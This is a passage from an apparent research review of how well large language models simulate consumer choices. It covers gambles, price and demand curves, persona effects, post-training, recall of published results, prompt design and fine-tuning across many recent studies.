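More recent models still show the pattern. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and three other models took the gamble in 94.3% to 99.9% of the cases where it had the higher expected value, and in at most 10% of the cases where it had the lower. Most models preferred the sure amount when the two values were equal, so they were not perfect maximisers. By contrast, Llama 4 Maverick took few gambles whether their expected value was higher or lower, and GPT-4o mini took more than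 half of those with the lower expected value.

In a shop, the same error would make predicted purchases depend too sharply on price. In the coffee example, the plain pack is worth $5 to shoppers, and the logit model predicts that 60% buy it at $4 and 40% at $6. If a language model's answers followed the same formula with coefficients four times as large, 83% would buy at $4 and 17% at $6. The estimated willingness to pay would still be $5, but the forecast would be too high below that price and too low above it. When posts by non-buyers are missing, the forecast is instead too high at every price.

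Research on products suggests that models choose less consistently when shopping than when gambling. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They changed only the setting, for example by describing the purchase as a small treat or as a routine replacement. Someone who cared only about price and quality would choose the same product each time. The average model chose the more expensive product more than twice as often in the indulgent settings.

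Sun and colleagues tested language models against the theory that indulgent settings make people less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Both changes appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and setting that they could analyse. They took the human pattern from theory and earlier experiments and recruited no participants, so their data don't show whether the models shifted more than people would.

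### Inferring what someone wants from what they chose

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem of inferring preferences from choices, which is closer to what a shopping assistant does when it learns from a user's past purchases. They used an experiment from Jern and colleagues (2017), in which participants saw 47 choices made by another person. Each choice included a particular candy, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly they suggested that the person liked it. Choosing the candy over a bundle of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer.

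The models judged the choices two at a time, for a total of 1,081 pairs. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human one, compared with 0.65 when it answered at once. With electric shocks in place of candies, the correlation after reasoning was 0.87.

When the prompt listed the options that someone had turned down, GPT-4o used them much as people do. So if a model draws the wrong conclusion from a review that names only the product bought, the cause is more likely to be the missing list of alternatives than an inability to reason about rejected options.

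The result also makes plausibility a poor test of a simulated consumer's answers. The participants' own rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with a model that treats the chooser as rational, so people also expect others to be more rational than they are. A manager may find simulated answers convincing because they match the manager's own overestimate of how rational consumers are. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles, but they cite research from 2006 in which people's predictions of others' choices were closer to expected value than their own choices were. GPT-4o's predictions may therefore be more like people's predictions of others' choices than like the choices people make.

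### Opinions and choices in SimBench

A model could also learn what people say about themselves better than what they do. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers and asked 45 models to predict how many people would pick each option. They scored each forecast against an even split:

score = 100 × (1 − distance from forecast to human answers / distance from even split to human answers)

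The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. A perfect forecast scores 100, and one as accurate as an even split scores 0. In the coffee example, 40% of shoppers buy, so an even split misses by 10 points. The simulated shopper's 55% misses by 15 points and scores −50. SimBench divides by the even split's average distance across the whole dataset, which prevents extreme scores on questions where people are almost evenly divided.

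The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. The models did best on surveys of opinions and self-descriptions and worse on choices, including the gambles in choices13k and the dilemmas in Moral Machine about whom to save in a traffic accident. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a gap between values and actions.

The data don't fully support that interpretation. Moral Machine participants faced no consequences from their choices, and Hu and colleagues describe its questions as asking what people would hypothetically do. Both sides of the comparison therefore include stated preferences. The gambles also require arithmetic, so assumed rationality could explain the low score on choices13k without any difference between what people say and what they do. The scoring may also contribute. If people split more evenly on gambles than on opinions, the same error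 in percentage points lowers the score more.

A cleaner test would offer the same product to two similar groups, one with real payment and one without, and check which group's choices the model matches.

### What post-training changes

Developers train a base model to continue text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses examples of good answers and ratings of the model's own answers. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as people disagreed more, with a correlation of −0.94, and eventually became a loss.

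Post-training made the average forecast worse when people's disagreement exceeded about 0.8 on a scale called normalised entropy, which runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 for an even split. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. Purchases of the coffee, at 40 to 60, would be above that threshold.

Hu and colleagues estimated that post-training raised scores by 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.74 points by narrowing the spread of answers. Some of the difference between the base and post-trained models may come from the method, because the researchers read the base models' forecasts from the probabilities of the answer letters but asked the post-trained models to state percentages.

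The mathematics of post-training shows how it can change a forecast. A common method rewards answers that raters like and penalises the model for moving away from the base model. If training reaches its optimum, then

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. For a yes-or-no question, this becomes

tuned log-odds = base log-odds + (reward for yes − reward for no) / β

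Suppose the base model correctly predicts that 40% of shoppers buy the coffee, and raters mildly prefer agreeable answers, so the last term is 0.6. The tuned model then answers yes 55% of the time, like the simulated shopper in the example. If the raters' preference is the same at every price, the log-odds shift by a constant and their slope stays the same. Missing posts by non-buyers produce the same pattern, so a researcher who sees too many yeses at every price can't tell from that whether the text or the training caused them.

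Raters might instead reward whichever answer seems more sensible. The last term would then be positive when the coffee is cheap and negative when it is expensive, so the model would overstate how much price affects people's choices.

Liang attributes two other tendencies to post-training, which encourages honesty and helpfulness. When Aher and colleagues (2023) simulated people answering ten general-knowledge questions, the answers were too accurate, and in one case most of the simulated participants got all ten right. Models are also more generous than the typical person in economic games. A consumer simulated by such a model might know more about products than real shoppers do and compare them more carefully.

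### Too little variety, and personas that decide too much

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, examined how much a simulated respondent's answers depend on the persona. They selected 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and built one persona from each participant's attributes. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then used each persona to answer 15 attitude questions that the participant had answered.

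A person's profile predicts part of their answer, and the rest is individual. Suchecki and Florès measured both parts relative to the total variance of human answers.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

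The simulated answers were closer than real people's answers to the typical answer for a profile, but they contained little information about the individual. Repeating the prompt did not reproduce the differences between people. Variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people with the same profile.

Checking only the total variance of a model's answers can miss these errors. The persona explained 69.5% of the variance in Gemini's answers, which implies that their total variance was about 89% of the human level. GPT-5-mini's was about 64%. A researcher who checked only total variance might have approved Gemini, although far too much of its variance came from differences between personas.

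The models also based their answers on few attributes. Personal values, such as the importance of tradition, accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third for people. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential attribute, the second most influential took its place in 13 of the 15 questions. Their experiment doesn't identify the cause, and they don't attribute the pattern to post-training. Emotions in a prompt can have a similar effect. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models prompted to feel mild fear never gambled. Fear makes people more cautious too, but less so.

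Personas whose traits determine their choices too strongly would exaggerate the differences between a shop's customer groups. Suppose 45% of high earners and 35% of low earners buy the coffee, but a model predicts 75% and 5%. If the groups are the same size, the average is 40% in both cases, so comparing totals would not reveal the error. Willingness-to-pay studies have found exaggerated differences of this kind between income groups.

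Too little variety within a group would also steepen demand. In the formula U = V + ε, shoppers who look identical to the researcher differ through ε. Halving the spread of ε has the same effect on choices as doubling all the coefficients in V, so a small change in price changes whether more people buy. A steep slope could come from assumed rationality, missing individual differences or both.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole sets of answers instead of one question at a time. They used 100 questions from each of two American surveys and measured how far real respondents were from the nearest simulated one, concentrating on the respondents who were hardest to match. They then divided this distance by the same distance measured between real people. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well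 as another human sample would.

The six models in the main test had ratios between 1.20 and 1.37. Drawing each answer separately and at random from the human percentages did better, with ratios of 1.16 in one survey and 1.25 in the other, but this method had the advantage of using the real answers of the people it was trying to match. The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B produced simulated people clustered around typical profiles in one survey, and Qwen3.5-9B produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent in the other.

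### Recalled results

A model may also predict an experiment's results well because they appeared in its training text, through papers, textbooks or public datasets. Such recall can hide the other errors. Suppose a model's predicted purchase rates are off by an average of 2 percentage points for the 60% of benchmark products whose results it can recall, and by 15 points for the rest. Its mean absolute error is 7.2 points on the benchmark but would be 15 on new products.

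The simplest check for recalled answers is to change the experiment so that the published answer no longer fits. Ge and colleagues used gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them. Liu and colleagues shuffled the items and their order in the candy experiment and asked for comparisons between pairs instead of one ranking of all 47 choices. These changes make it hard for a model to reproduce a published table, but it could still recall the original paper's general conclusion that people treat others as rational.

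The human answers to the gambles in choices13k were public, but GPT-4o's reasoned forecasts had a correlation of only 0.61 with them. The forecasts would have been much closer if the model had memorised those answers and used them.

A model can probably recall a conclusion more easily than the numbers behind it. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used GPT-4 to repeat a published experiment in which people forecast the next day's demand from past sales. The experiment measured how strongly they reacted to new figures. In a stable market, where the best score is 0, people averaged 0.59 and GPT-4 scored 0.16. In an unstable market, where the best score is 0.94, people averaged 0.89 and GPT-4 scored 0.33. GPT-4 reproduced both published findings, overreaction in the stable market and underreaction in the unstable one, but not their size.

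A model that had learned the paper's conclusions without its data would behave this way, but so would a model that reacted weakly to everything, so the experiment can't show which happened. The study describes its models as more rational than people on average, but on this task GPT-4 was closer than people to the best reaction only in the stable market.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that SimBench's datasets may have appeared in training text, but argue that predicting percentages for a whole group reduces the problem. Their argument is only partly convincing, because reports on opinion surveys print these percentages, and recall could contribute to the better scores on opinions. Liang also cautions that success on known experiments does not guarantee success on new ones. The best test would use data collected after the model's training ended and not yet published.

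### Whether newer models and behavioural training help

Defenders of simulation can object that many of these results come from old or small models, and evidence from 2026 supports them for some errors. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments on human biases with several families of models. Answers about preferences became more human-like in larger and more advanced models, but answers about beliefs, such as estimates of probability, often became rational instead. Newer models could therefore be better at predicting what shoppers like but worse at predicting how they judge a discount or a risk.

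*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found a similar mixture in gambling choices by OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Some measured tendencies moved closer to those of people, but the newer models chose more consistently than people do. Kumagae and Kaneko obtained better coverage from some stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these models matched a simple statistical model that used the human percentages and the correlations between questions.

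Extra reasoning has helped less. Hu and colleagues found that it changed SimBench scores by less than 2 points in either direction. In Sun and colleagues' shopping experiment, larger models and more reasoning did not reliably produce human-like choices.

Training on records of behaviour is the more direct remedy. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on tasks based on economic games and personality surveys. General-purpose models predicted the average better but underestimated how much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data preserved those differences but were often worse at predicting individuals. Huang and colleagues then showed that fine-tuning on a wide range of behavioural data could improve both the prediction of individuals and the match to how much people differ.

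The benefit of fine-tuning on behaviour doesn't necessarily carry over to new tasks. Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments, did better than its base model on SimBench but scored only 8.54, compared with 16.56 for the ordinary post-trained version. It also performed close to chance in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), where participants gathered information before making a final choice. Both results concern models built on an older Llama, so they don't rule out better results from a newer one. For now, the evidence for fine-tuning on behaviour is strongest when the training data resemble the choices a researcher wants to predict.

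### Choosing among prompts and settings

Before comparing a model with people, a researcher has to choose the model, the temperature, the details in the persona and how to ask the questions. Analytic flexibility is the freedom to make these choices in many defensible ways. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much this flexibility matters by simulating the same 85 people answering two psychological questionnaires under 252 configurations. The configurations combined nine models, each with several settings, with three levels of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions.

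The configurations differed widely in how well they ranked the participants, matched the spread of their answers and recovered the correlation between the two questionnaires. Those that did well on one criterion often did badly on another. Cummins then repeated part of a published study by Argyle and colleagues (2023) with 66 configurations. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so researchers using the same human data could have reported either a failure or a success.

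Choosing which configuration to report can bias the result even when all the configurations are equally good. Suppose 66 configurations have the same true correlation with human answers, and each measurement has an independent sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the highest measured correlation would be about 0.12 above the true value. Reporting only the lowest would understate the correlation by the same amount.

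Rewording the prompt can also hide the cause of an error. If simulated shoppers say yes too often, a researcher could add a line about tight budgets and try different wordings until the purchase share matches that of real shoppers. The match would not show whether the original error came from missing non-buyers, an agreeable model or a prompt that didn't mention leaving the shop. To check whether the correction works more generally, the researcher could choose the wording on one set of products and test it on another, at several prices.

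## Price in the prompt and the shape of simulated demand curves

A simulated consumer that matches people at one price can still fail badly at others. Asking about many prices gives a demand curve, which shows the share of shoppers who would buy at each price. The curve's shape helps to find the cause of an error. If non-buyers are missing or the model tends to agree with whatever it is asked, the curve would be too high at every price. If the model assumes that shoppers are more rational than they are, the curve would be too steep. Language models have also produced curves in which a lower price makes shoppers less willing to buy, which none of these causes would explain.

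### Forty groceries at eleven prices

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) selected 40 top-selling Walmart products, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at $8.26, each from a different category of groceries or household goods. They tested each product at 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price in steps of 20%. They told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, that it was a customer in a grocery shop, gave it the product and price, and asked whether it would buy. They asked each question 50 times, for 22,000 answers in all.

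For comparison, 991 Americans from a sample chosen to match the census answered a similar question about all 40 products, each at a random price, which gave about 90 human answers for each combination of product and price. None of them had to buy anything, so the human benchmark is stated purchase intention, and the experiment can't show how well the model predicts sales.

The human curve sloped downwards, as economists would expect. The model's curve was an inverted U, in which purchases rose with price at first and then fell. It kept this shape when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which the model might have handled badly because zero prices are rare in ordinary writing. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) repeated the simulation with the larger GPT-4o, told it to reason before answering,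 and still got an inverted U.

The errors were also large. With a prompt of this kind, GPT-4o-mini's purchase probabilities differed from the human ones by an average of 53 percentage points (a mean absolute error of 0.532). Guessing 50% for every product at every price would never be off by more than 50 percentage points.

### What the model assumes when the price changes

Gui and Toubia looked for the cause by asking the model to fill in facts that the purchase question had left out. In separate prompts, they gave it the product's current price and asked what the customer had paid for the product last time, what a similar product from another brand cost, or how many days remained until the product expired. All three numbers rose with the product's current price.

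When a researcher in a real experiment shows one respondent coffee at $4 and another coffee at $8, chance alone decides who sees which price, and the rival brand on the shelf costs the same either way. For a simulated shopper, the model has to fill in the shopper's past and the other products on the shelf. It uses the price as a clue, so these details can change along with the price.

Assumptions like these could produce the inverted U. In the coffee example, the log-odds of buying are 2.0 − 0.4·p, where p is the price, and the regular price is $6. Suppose the model's predictions reflect an assumption that the rival's price rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar on the coffee, and that each dollar on the rival's price adds 0.3 to the log-odds of buying the coffee. The slope then flattens from −0.40 to −0.25 per dollar. Suppose the predictions also reflect an assumption that coffee below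 the regular price may be old or faulty, which takes 0.5 off the log-odds for each dollar of discount. The slope is then +0.25 below $6 and still −0.25 above it.

| Price of the coffee | Share who buy, nothing else changing | Share who buy under the model's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 77% | 20% |
| $6 | 40% | 40% |
| $10 | 12% | 20% |

The forecast is accurate at the usual price of $6, but far too low at a bargain price and too high at an expensive one. A researcher who tested only the $6 pack would miss both errors.

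Gui and Toubia's evidence for this mechanism is good but indirect. They asked the model about past prices and expiry dates in separate prompts, so its answers may not match what it assumes when it only has to answer "purchase" or "not purchase".

### Prices that someone sets and prices that shoppers find

The model's assumptions are sensible for everyday life, since where one brand of coffee is expensive, the others usually are too. But a price in a prompt can be interpreted in two ways, which lead to different answers.

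Suppose half of coffee drinkers buy from supermarkets, which normally charge $4 a pack, and the other half buy from speciality shops, which normally charge $6. The speciality shoppers are keener on coffee.

| | Share who buy at $4 | Share who buy at $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket shoppers | 45% | 25% |
| Speciality shoppers | 75% | 55% |
| Shoppers who normally meet this price | 45% | 55% |
| All shoppers, if an experimenter sets this price everywhere | 60% | 40% |

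An analyst with ordinary sales records sees supermarkets charging $4 and speciality shops charging $6, so purchases appear to rise with price. Statisticians write P(Y | price) for the chance of a purchase Y among people who happen to face a given price. An experimenter who sets the price in both kinds of shop finds that purchases fall as the price rises. The chance of a purchase when the price is set this way is P(Y | do(price)), in a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed to separate acting from observing. A manager considering a price rise needs this second quantity.

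Gui and Toubia express the gap between the two with a standard formula:

observed slope = causal effect of price + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

D is the price, and U is everything else that affects the purchase, including how much people like coffee. The causal effect of price is −10 percentage points per dollar. Shoppers at the more expensive shops like coffee more, which adds 15 points, so the observed slope is +5. If an experimenter draws prices at random, the last term, which represents this difference between shoppers, is zero.

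Most training text describes prices that people came across, so a model may well answer the observational question when the researcher meant the causal one. Gui and Toubia call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. They prove that no model can then answer both correctly, because one prompt gets one answer (here, one purchase probability) and the two questions need different ones.

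The theorem correctly rules out a model that can infer every researcher's meaning from identical words. This is a narrower limit than it may seem, because a researcher needs the right answer to only one of the two questions. A model that always treated a stated price as experimental would give that answer, even from an ambiguous prompt.

Adding detail to the prompt can make the ambiguity worse. Gui and Toubia give the example of a customer who has read an article about sugar and now sees Coca-Cola at $4.99, with its sugar content and a soda tax displayed. The experimenter might be varying the price, the article or the sugar label, and each calls for a different comparison. *Experimental and Observational Inferences from LLMs* raises the same problem for simulated experiments in political science.

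People read much the same ambiguous question and still produced a sensible curve. Gui and Toubia's explanation is that human participants exist independently of the experiment, so their income, habits and past purchases can't change with the price on the screen. The design may also have helped, because anyone who sees free beer, then dog food at twice the usual price, then 38 more such offers can guess that the prices are arbitrary. The model received each price in a separate conversation. This difference, which Gui and Toubia acknowledge, means that their human respondents were probably less blind to the experiment than the model was.

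### Filling in the missing facts

One remedy is to state the facts that the model would otherwise invent. Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o-mini create 500 personas for each product, with details such as age, income and household, while the price was still blank. They then showed every persona each of the 11 prices. Because the personas stayed the same at every price, their income could no longer rise with the price. The average curve improved but still didn't match the human one.

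Next, using Coca-Cola as the example, they fixed the rival brand's price at $8.26. The demand curve became a step, because the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and refused it whenever it cost more. Real shoppers often don't know what the other brand costs, and many would pay a little extra for the one they like.

Gui and Toubia attribute the step to focalism, giving undue weight to whatever the prompt mentions. In ordinary data analysis, a researcher adjusts for the rival's price after people have made their choices, so the adjustment can't affect what they chose. In a simulation, the rival's price has to go into the prompt, where it becomes part of the decision.

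Gui and Toubia set the temperature to zero in these runs, so the model always gave its more likely answer, which may have made the step in the simulated demand curve steeper. If every persona's chance of buying fell from 55% to 45% as Coca-Cola became the more expensive brand, the recorded share of buyers would fall from 100% to zero.

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, used a setting that avoids this. They asked GPT-4o to choose between Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies and neither, 1,000 times at each price, with answers drawn in proportion to the model's probabilities. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, while Pampers cost between 25 and 40 cents. Below 30 cents, the model almost always chose Pampers. Above 30 cents, demand for Pampers generally fell, reaching about half at 34 cents, though it oddly rose at the round prices of 35 and 40 cents. The rival's price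 still affected demand strongly, but the drop was more gradual.

Sun and Zhang's prompt also described the two brands. When they left the descriptions out in a side test, the model tended to do little more than compare the two prices. That fits focalism, because the prompt then contained almost nothing else. But Sun and Zhang collected no human choices, so their smoother curve could still be wrong.

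Reading the model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers gave accurate estimates of the model's own demand curve with about one-twentieth of the runs.

Gui and Toubia then tested how much detail is too much by adding personality and decision-making scores to the prompt in stages. The scores came from a public panel that Toubia and colleagues had built (2025) and described people who had also answered the pricing survey.

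| Details in the prompt, each row adding to the last | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic details | 0.225 |
| Tightwad-spendthrift score | 0.097 |
| Impatience (two measures) | 0.099 |
| Risk aversion | 0.141 |
| Loss aversion, financial literacy, numeracy | 0.171 |
| Mental accounting, two decision styles, environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
| Big Five personality traits | 0.193 |

The tightwad-spendthrift score measures whether people find it hard to spend money or hard to stop spending it. Adding it more than halved the error, but the scores added later undid most of that gain. Risk aversion, a score about lotteries that has little to do with buying crisps, increased the error the most.

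Focalism would explain this pattern, as Gui and Toubia cautiously suggest. But they added the scores in only one order, so the figures can't show whether the risk aversion score itself increased the error or whether any extra detail at that point would have done the same. A researcher could check by adding an irrelevant detail, such as the respondent's shoe size. If the error rises just as much, the model is giving weight to details merely because they are in the prompt.

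### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to unblind the prompt by telling the model how the experiment was designed. Researchers normally hide the design from human participants so that participants don't change their behaviour to suit the experimenter. In the unblinded prompt, Gui and Toubia described the model as an expert in predicting customer behaviour. They explained that the price in the survey was drawn at random between a stated minimum and maximum, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the draw.

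For GPT-4o-mini, the mean absolute error fell by a quarter, from 0.532 to 0.397. Every model tested improved, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1 and including reasoning models, with gains of 1% to more than 60%. An average error of about 40 percentage points is still very poor. If the human purchase rates all lay between 20% and 80%, guessing 50% every time would do better.

Besides telling the model about the experiment, the unblinded prompt changed its role from customer to forecaster, and that change alone might improve the predictions. The prompt also revealed the regular price. Coca-Cola's prices ran from zero to $16.52, and its regular price, $8.26, is exactly the midpoint, so the model could work out whether an offer was cheap or expensive.

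Kong and colleagues' experiment helps with the first of these doubts. They kept the original customer prompt and added a short introduction saying that the study showed each participant a product at one of 11 prices between 0% and 200% of its regular value. GPT-4o's purchase rate started near 100% at the lowest prices and fell steadily to around 40% at the highest, so the prompt could produce a downward-sloping curve without asking the model to forecast. But the introduction also mentioned the regular price. A cleaner test would state the regular price in one prompt and the random draw in another, to see which makes the curve slope downward.

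Kong and colleagues also read the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. Under the original prompt, it treated a price of zero as a probable error and declined to buy. With the introduction, it accepted that the product was free. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer. Gui and Toubia's curve was also still an inverted U without the zero price, so misreading that price can't be the whole explanation for its shape. But the reasoning does show that a model can treat a very low price as a sign that something is wrong.

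Kong and colleagues also tried unblinding on two harder tasks, a queueing experiment and a crowdfunding game, where participants have to work out a product's quality from what others do. Describing the experiment to the model wasn't enough to reproduce the human results. They succeeded only after also telling the model how to reason, and for the crowdfunding game this included telling it to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A researcher learns less from getting the expected result when the prompt already contains the expected reasoning.

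Another way around the problem is to show all the prices together. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) does this with clothes from H&M, asking for a purchase probability at each price on a list. The same imagined shopper then faces every price, so the shopper's background is less likely to change from one price to the next. But a list of ten prices makes price hard to ignore, and focalism could exaggerate the response to price.

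### Fine-tuning on the survey

Gui and Toubia also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the human answers. To see whether the training carried over to new products, they divided the products into drinks, refrigerated goods, snacks and baked goods, and household and pet supplies. They trained on three groups and tested on the fourth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. The prompts could be blinded or unblinded in both training and testing.

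| Model | Error with a blinded test prompt | Error with an unblinded test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned with blinded prompts | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned with unblinded prompts | 0.130 | 0.113 |

Fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction in error. It removed three-quarters of the error without unblinding, and unblinding at both stages then lowered it from 0.134 to 0.113. This difference matters to anyone choosing between paying for human data and rewriting prompts, although rewriting a prompt costs almost nothing.

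Fine-tuning had excluded the test products but used the same question, respondents and price spacing. A simple forecast, made without a language model, could express each price as a percentage of the regular price, average the human curves for the other three groups, and apply the result to the fourth. The fine-tuned model would have to beat that forecast to show that it had learned anything about particular products. With the unblinded prompt, the model could use much the same method, because the prompt states the range of prices.

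The best error, 0.113, is also a distance from what people said, so even a model that learned the survey perfectly would carry its hypothetical bias into a forecast of sales. (Gui and Toubia also added Amazon purchase records to the training data, an experiment that belongs with the tests for missing alternatives.)

Much of the error came from the prompt, because rewording it improved the forecasts without any change to the model's training. The training text also contributed, since the model presumably learned from it that expensive shops charge high prices for everything. An ambiguous prompt then leads the model to apply that knowledge where it makes the forecasts worse.

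### Price and quality in models from 2026

Newer models respond to price in the right direction when they can see both options. In the shopping experiment where indulgent settings more than doubled the choice of the premium product, Sun and colleagues also raised that product's price to as much as double while keeping its description the same, and then varied the quality described while keeping the price the same. They could measure these responses in ten of their 12 models, including DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM 5.2. All ten chose the premium product less often as its price rose and more often as its description improved. On average, doubling its price relative to the standard product lowered its share by 15 percentage points, while doubling its relative quality score raised its share by 44 points.

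These results don't show that newer models no longer produce inverted-U demand curves. The prompt stated the rival's price, so the model didn't have to infer it, and the premium product was never suspiciously cheap. The models also had to choose one of the two products, so the results don't show how many shoppers would buy neither.

The comparison with people is less favourable. In an indulgent setting, people are expected to put less weight on price and more on quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and setting showed both changes, while 62% showed one and 12% showed neither. If the direction of each change were random, both would appear 25% of the time. Counted separately, 57% of the changes went in the human direction, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

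Describing a page of staff picks instead of a page sorted by price produced both changes in six of the ten models, but describing a purchase as an upgrade instead of a routine replacement produced both in none. Four Qwen models that reasoned before answering showed both changes when given explicit instructions to think about enjoying the product or about completing the purchase, but reasoning had no consistent effect in other settings.

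Earlier items in a prompt also affected later choices. Sun and colleagues placed eight example purchases of other products before a neutral question. When all eight were indulgent instead of practical, the average share of premium choices rose from 49% to 74%. A researcher who asks about several products in one prompt to save money could therefore change the answers.

In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) found that a few words about the shopper can determine whether price affects a model's choices at all. They showed three models pictures of a shelf with 12 products and price tags and asked each model to choose one product. They measured price elasticity, the percentage change in a product's share of choices when its price rises by 1%. A value of −2 means that a product loses about 2% of its share when its price rises by 1%.

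| Model | Elasticity, no budget mentioned | Elasticity, shopper on a tight budget |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | +0.08 | −2.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.05 | −2.69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.36 | −5.64 |

Price had little effect on the models' choices when they weren't given a budget, although they could read the price tags almost perfectly when asked. With a budget, Qwen and Claude produced price elasticities close to −2.62, the average of 1,851 elasticities that other researchers had estimated from brand sales.

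Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models respond to price as budget shoppers do. But the published average covers all the brands' customers, including those with money to spare. If half of a simulated population had a tight budget, the other half had no budget limit, and both halves bought the product equally often, the overall elasticity would be about −1.1 for Qwen and −1.3 for Claude, about half the published figure.

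Kim and colleagues also ran a simpler test, putting two copies of the same product on a shelf, one at 80% of its list price and the other at 125%. In the role of a budget shopper, Qwen took the cheaper copy in only 58.7% of the choices between them. A person on a tight budget who had seen both prices would have no reason to take the more expensive one. An elasticity close to the human average can therefore come from individual choices that make little sense.

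### What a booking agent buys

Some experiments test language models as purchasing agents rather than as simulated consumers, though the two kinds of test look similar. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, with two or three on offer each time, and varied the prices and some other details. He asked the models to book a room for one night, without giving them a persona or asking what a traveller would do.

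Five of the language models nearly always picked whichever hotel came first, so their choices couldn't be used to infer preferences. Kireyev fitted logit models to the choices of the others. For most of them, a higher price lowered the log-odds of a booking, but by very different amounts. If two hotels are equally likely to be chosen and one raises its price by 10%, its share falls to about 34% with GPT-5.4 and to 49% with Qwen3 30B-A3B.

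The demand curves also differed in shape. Price hardly affected Llama 3.2 3B's choices until about $200 a night, above which demand fell sharply. With other listed features held equal, GPT-5.4 Nano preferred slightly more expensive rooms to the very cheapest, which resembles the rising part of Gui and Toubia's curve. Kireyev interprets such bumps as a sign that the model takes a low price to mean low quality.

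He then calculated what each model would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review score, taking a $250 room as the reference:

willingness to pay = $250 × (weight on review score / weight on the logarithm of price)

Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the value of a point ranged from $68 to $1,071. On the two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Kireyev compared the valuations with published studies of hotel prices and bookings, most of which imply that people pay between nothing and about $60 for a point. Even the lowest model estimate was above that range.

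That gap would be a prediction error if the models were simulating consumers, but PriceBench didn't ask them to predict anyone's choices. It tests how an agent would spend a user's money. A model might correctly predict that most travellers wouldn't pay $269, the median among the 20 models, for an extra review point, and still choose the better hotel when left to choose on its own. The comparison with people is also loose, since no travellers have made the same 3,600 choices and the published studies measure value in different ways.

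The agent's own taste could still affect a simulation when the persona doesn't specify preferences about price or quality. Kireyev's results suggest that a prompt can easily change that taste. When he added a mild description of a client, the dollar value placed on reviews rose in all six models that he retested, from $70 to $215 for Gemma2 9B. When he asked for reasoning first, it fell in all five models that completed the test, from $1,020 to $147 for Phi-4 Mini. A researcher who simulates travellers could run the same choices once with an empty prompt to see which hotels the model picks by default. If thrifty and wealthy personas both drift towards those hotels, the model's default taste is influencing the forecast.

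## Willingness to pay for products and features

Willingness to pay for a feature should be among the easier things for a language model to predict, because a constant error in the log-odds of buying doesn't affect it. Brand and colleagues tested this on toothpaste, deodorant, laptops and tablets. Most of their results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had replaced long before this version of the paper was published in October 2025. The estimates are therefore out of date, but the model's errors show what to look for in newer models.

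### Asking for choices instead of prices

Brand and colleagues asked GPT 1,000 times for the most a customer would pay for a Surface Laptop 3. The median answer was $1,000, close to the laptop's market price. The median was $15 for a glass of wine in a restaurant and $2.50 for a soda.

These answers look sensible, but they may only repeat listed prices. Taken literally, the laptop answer also means that about half the customers would buy that particular laptop at its usual price, which is hard to believe.

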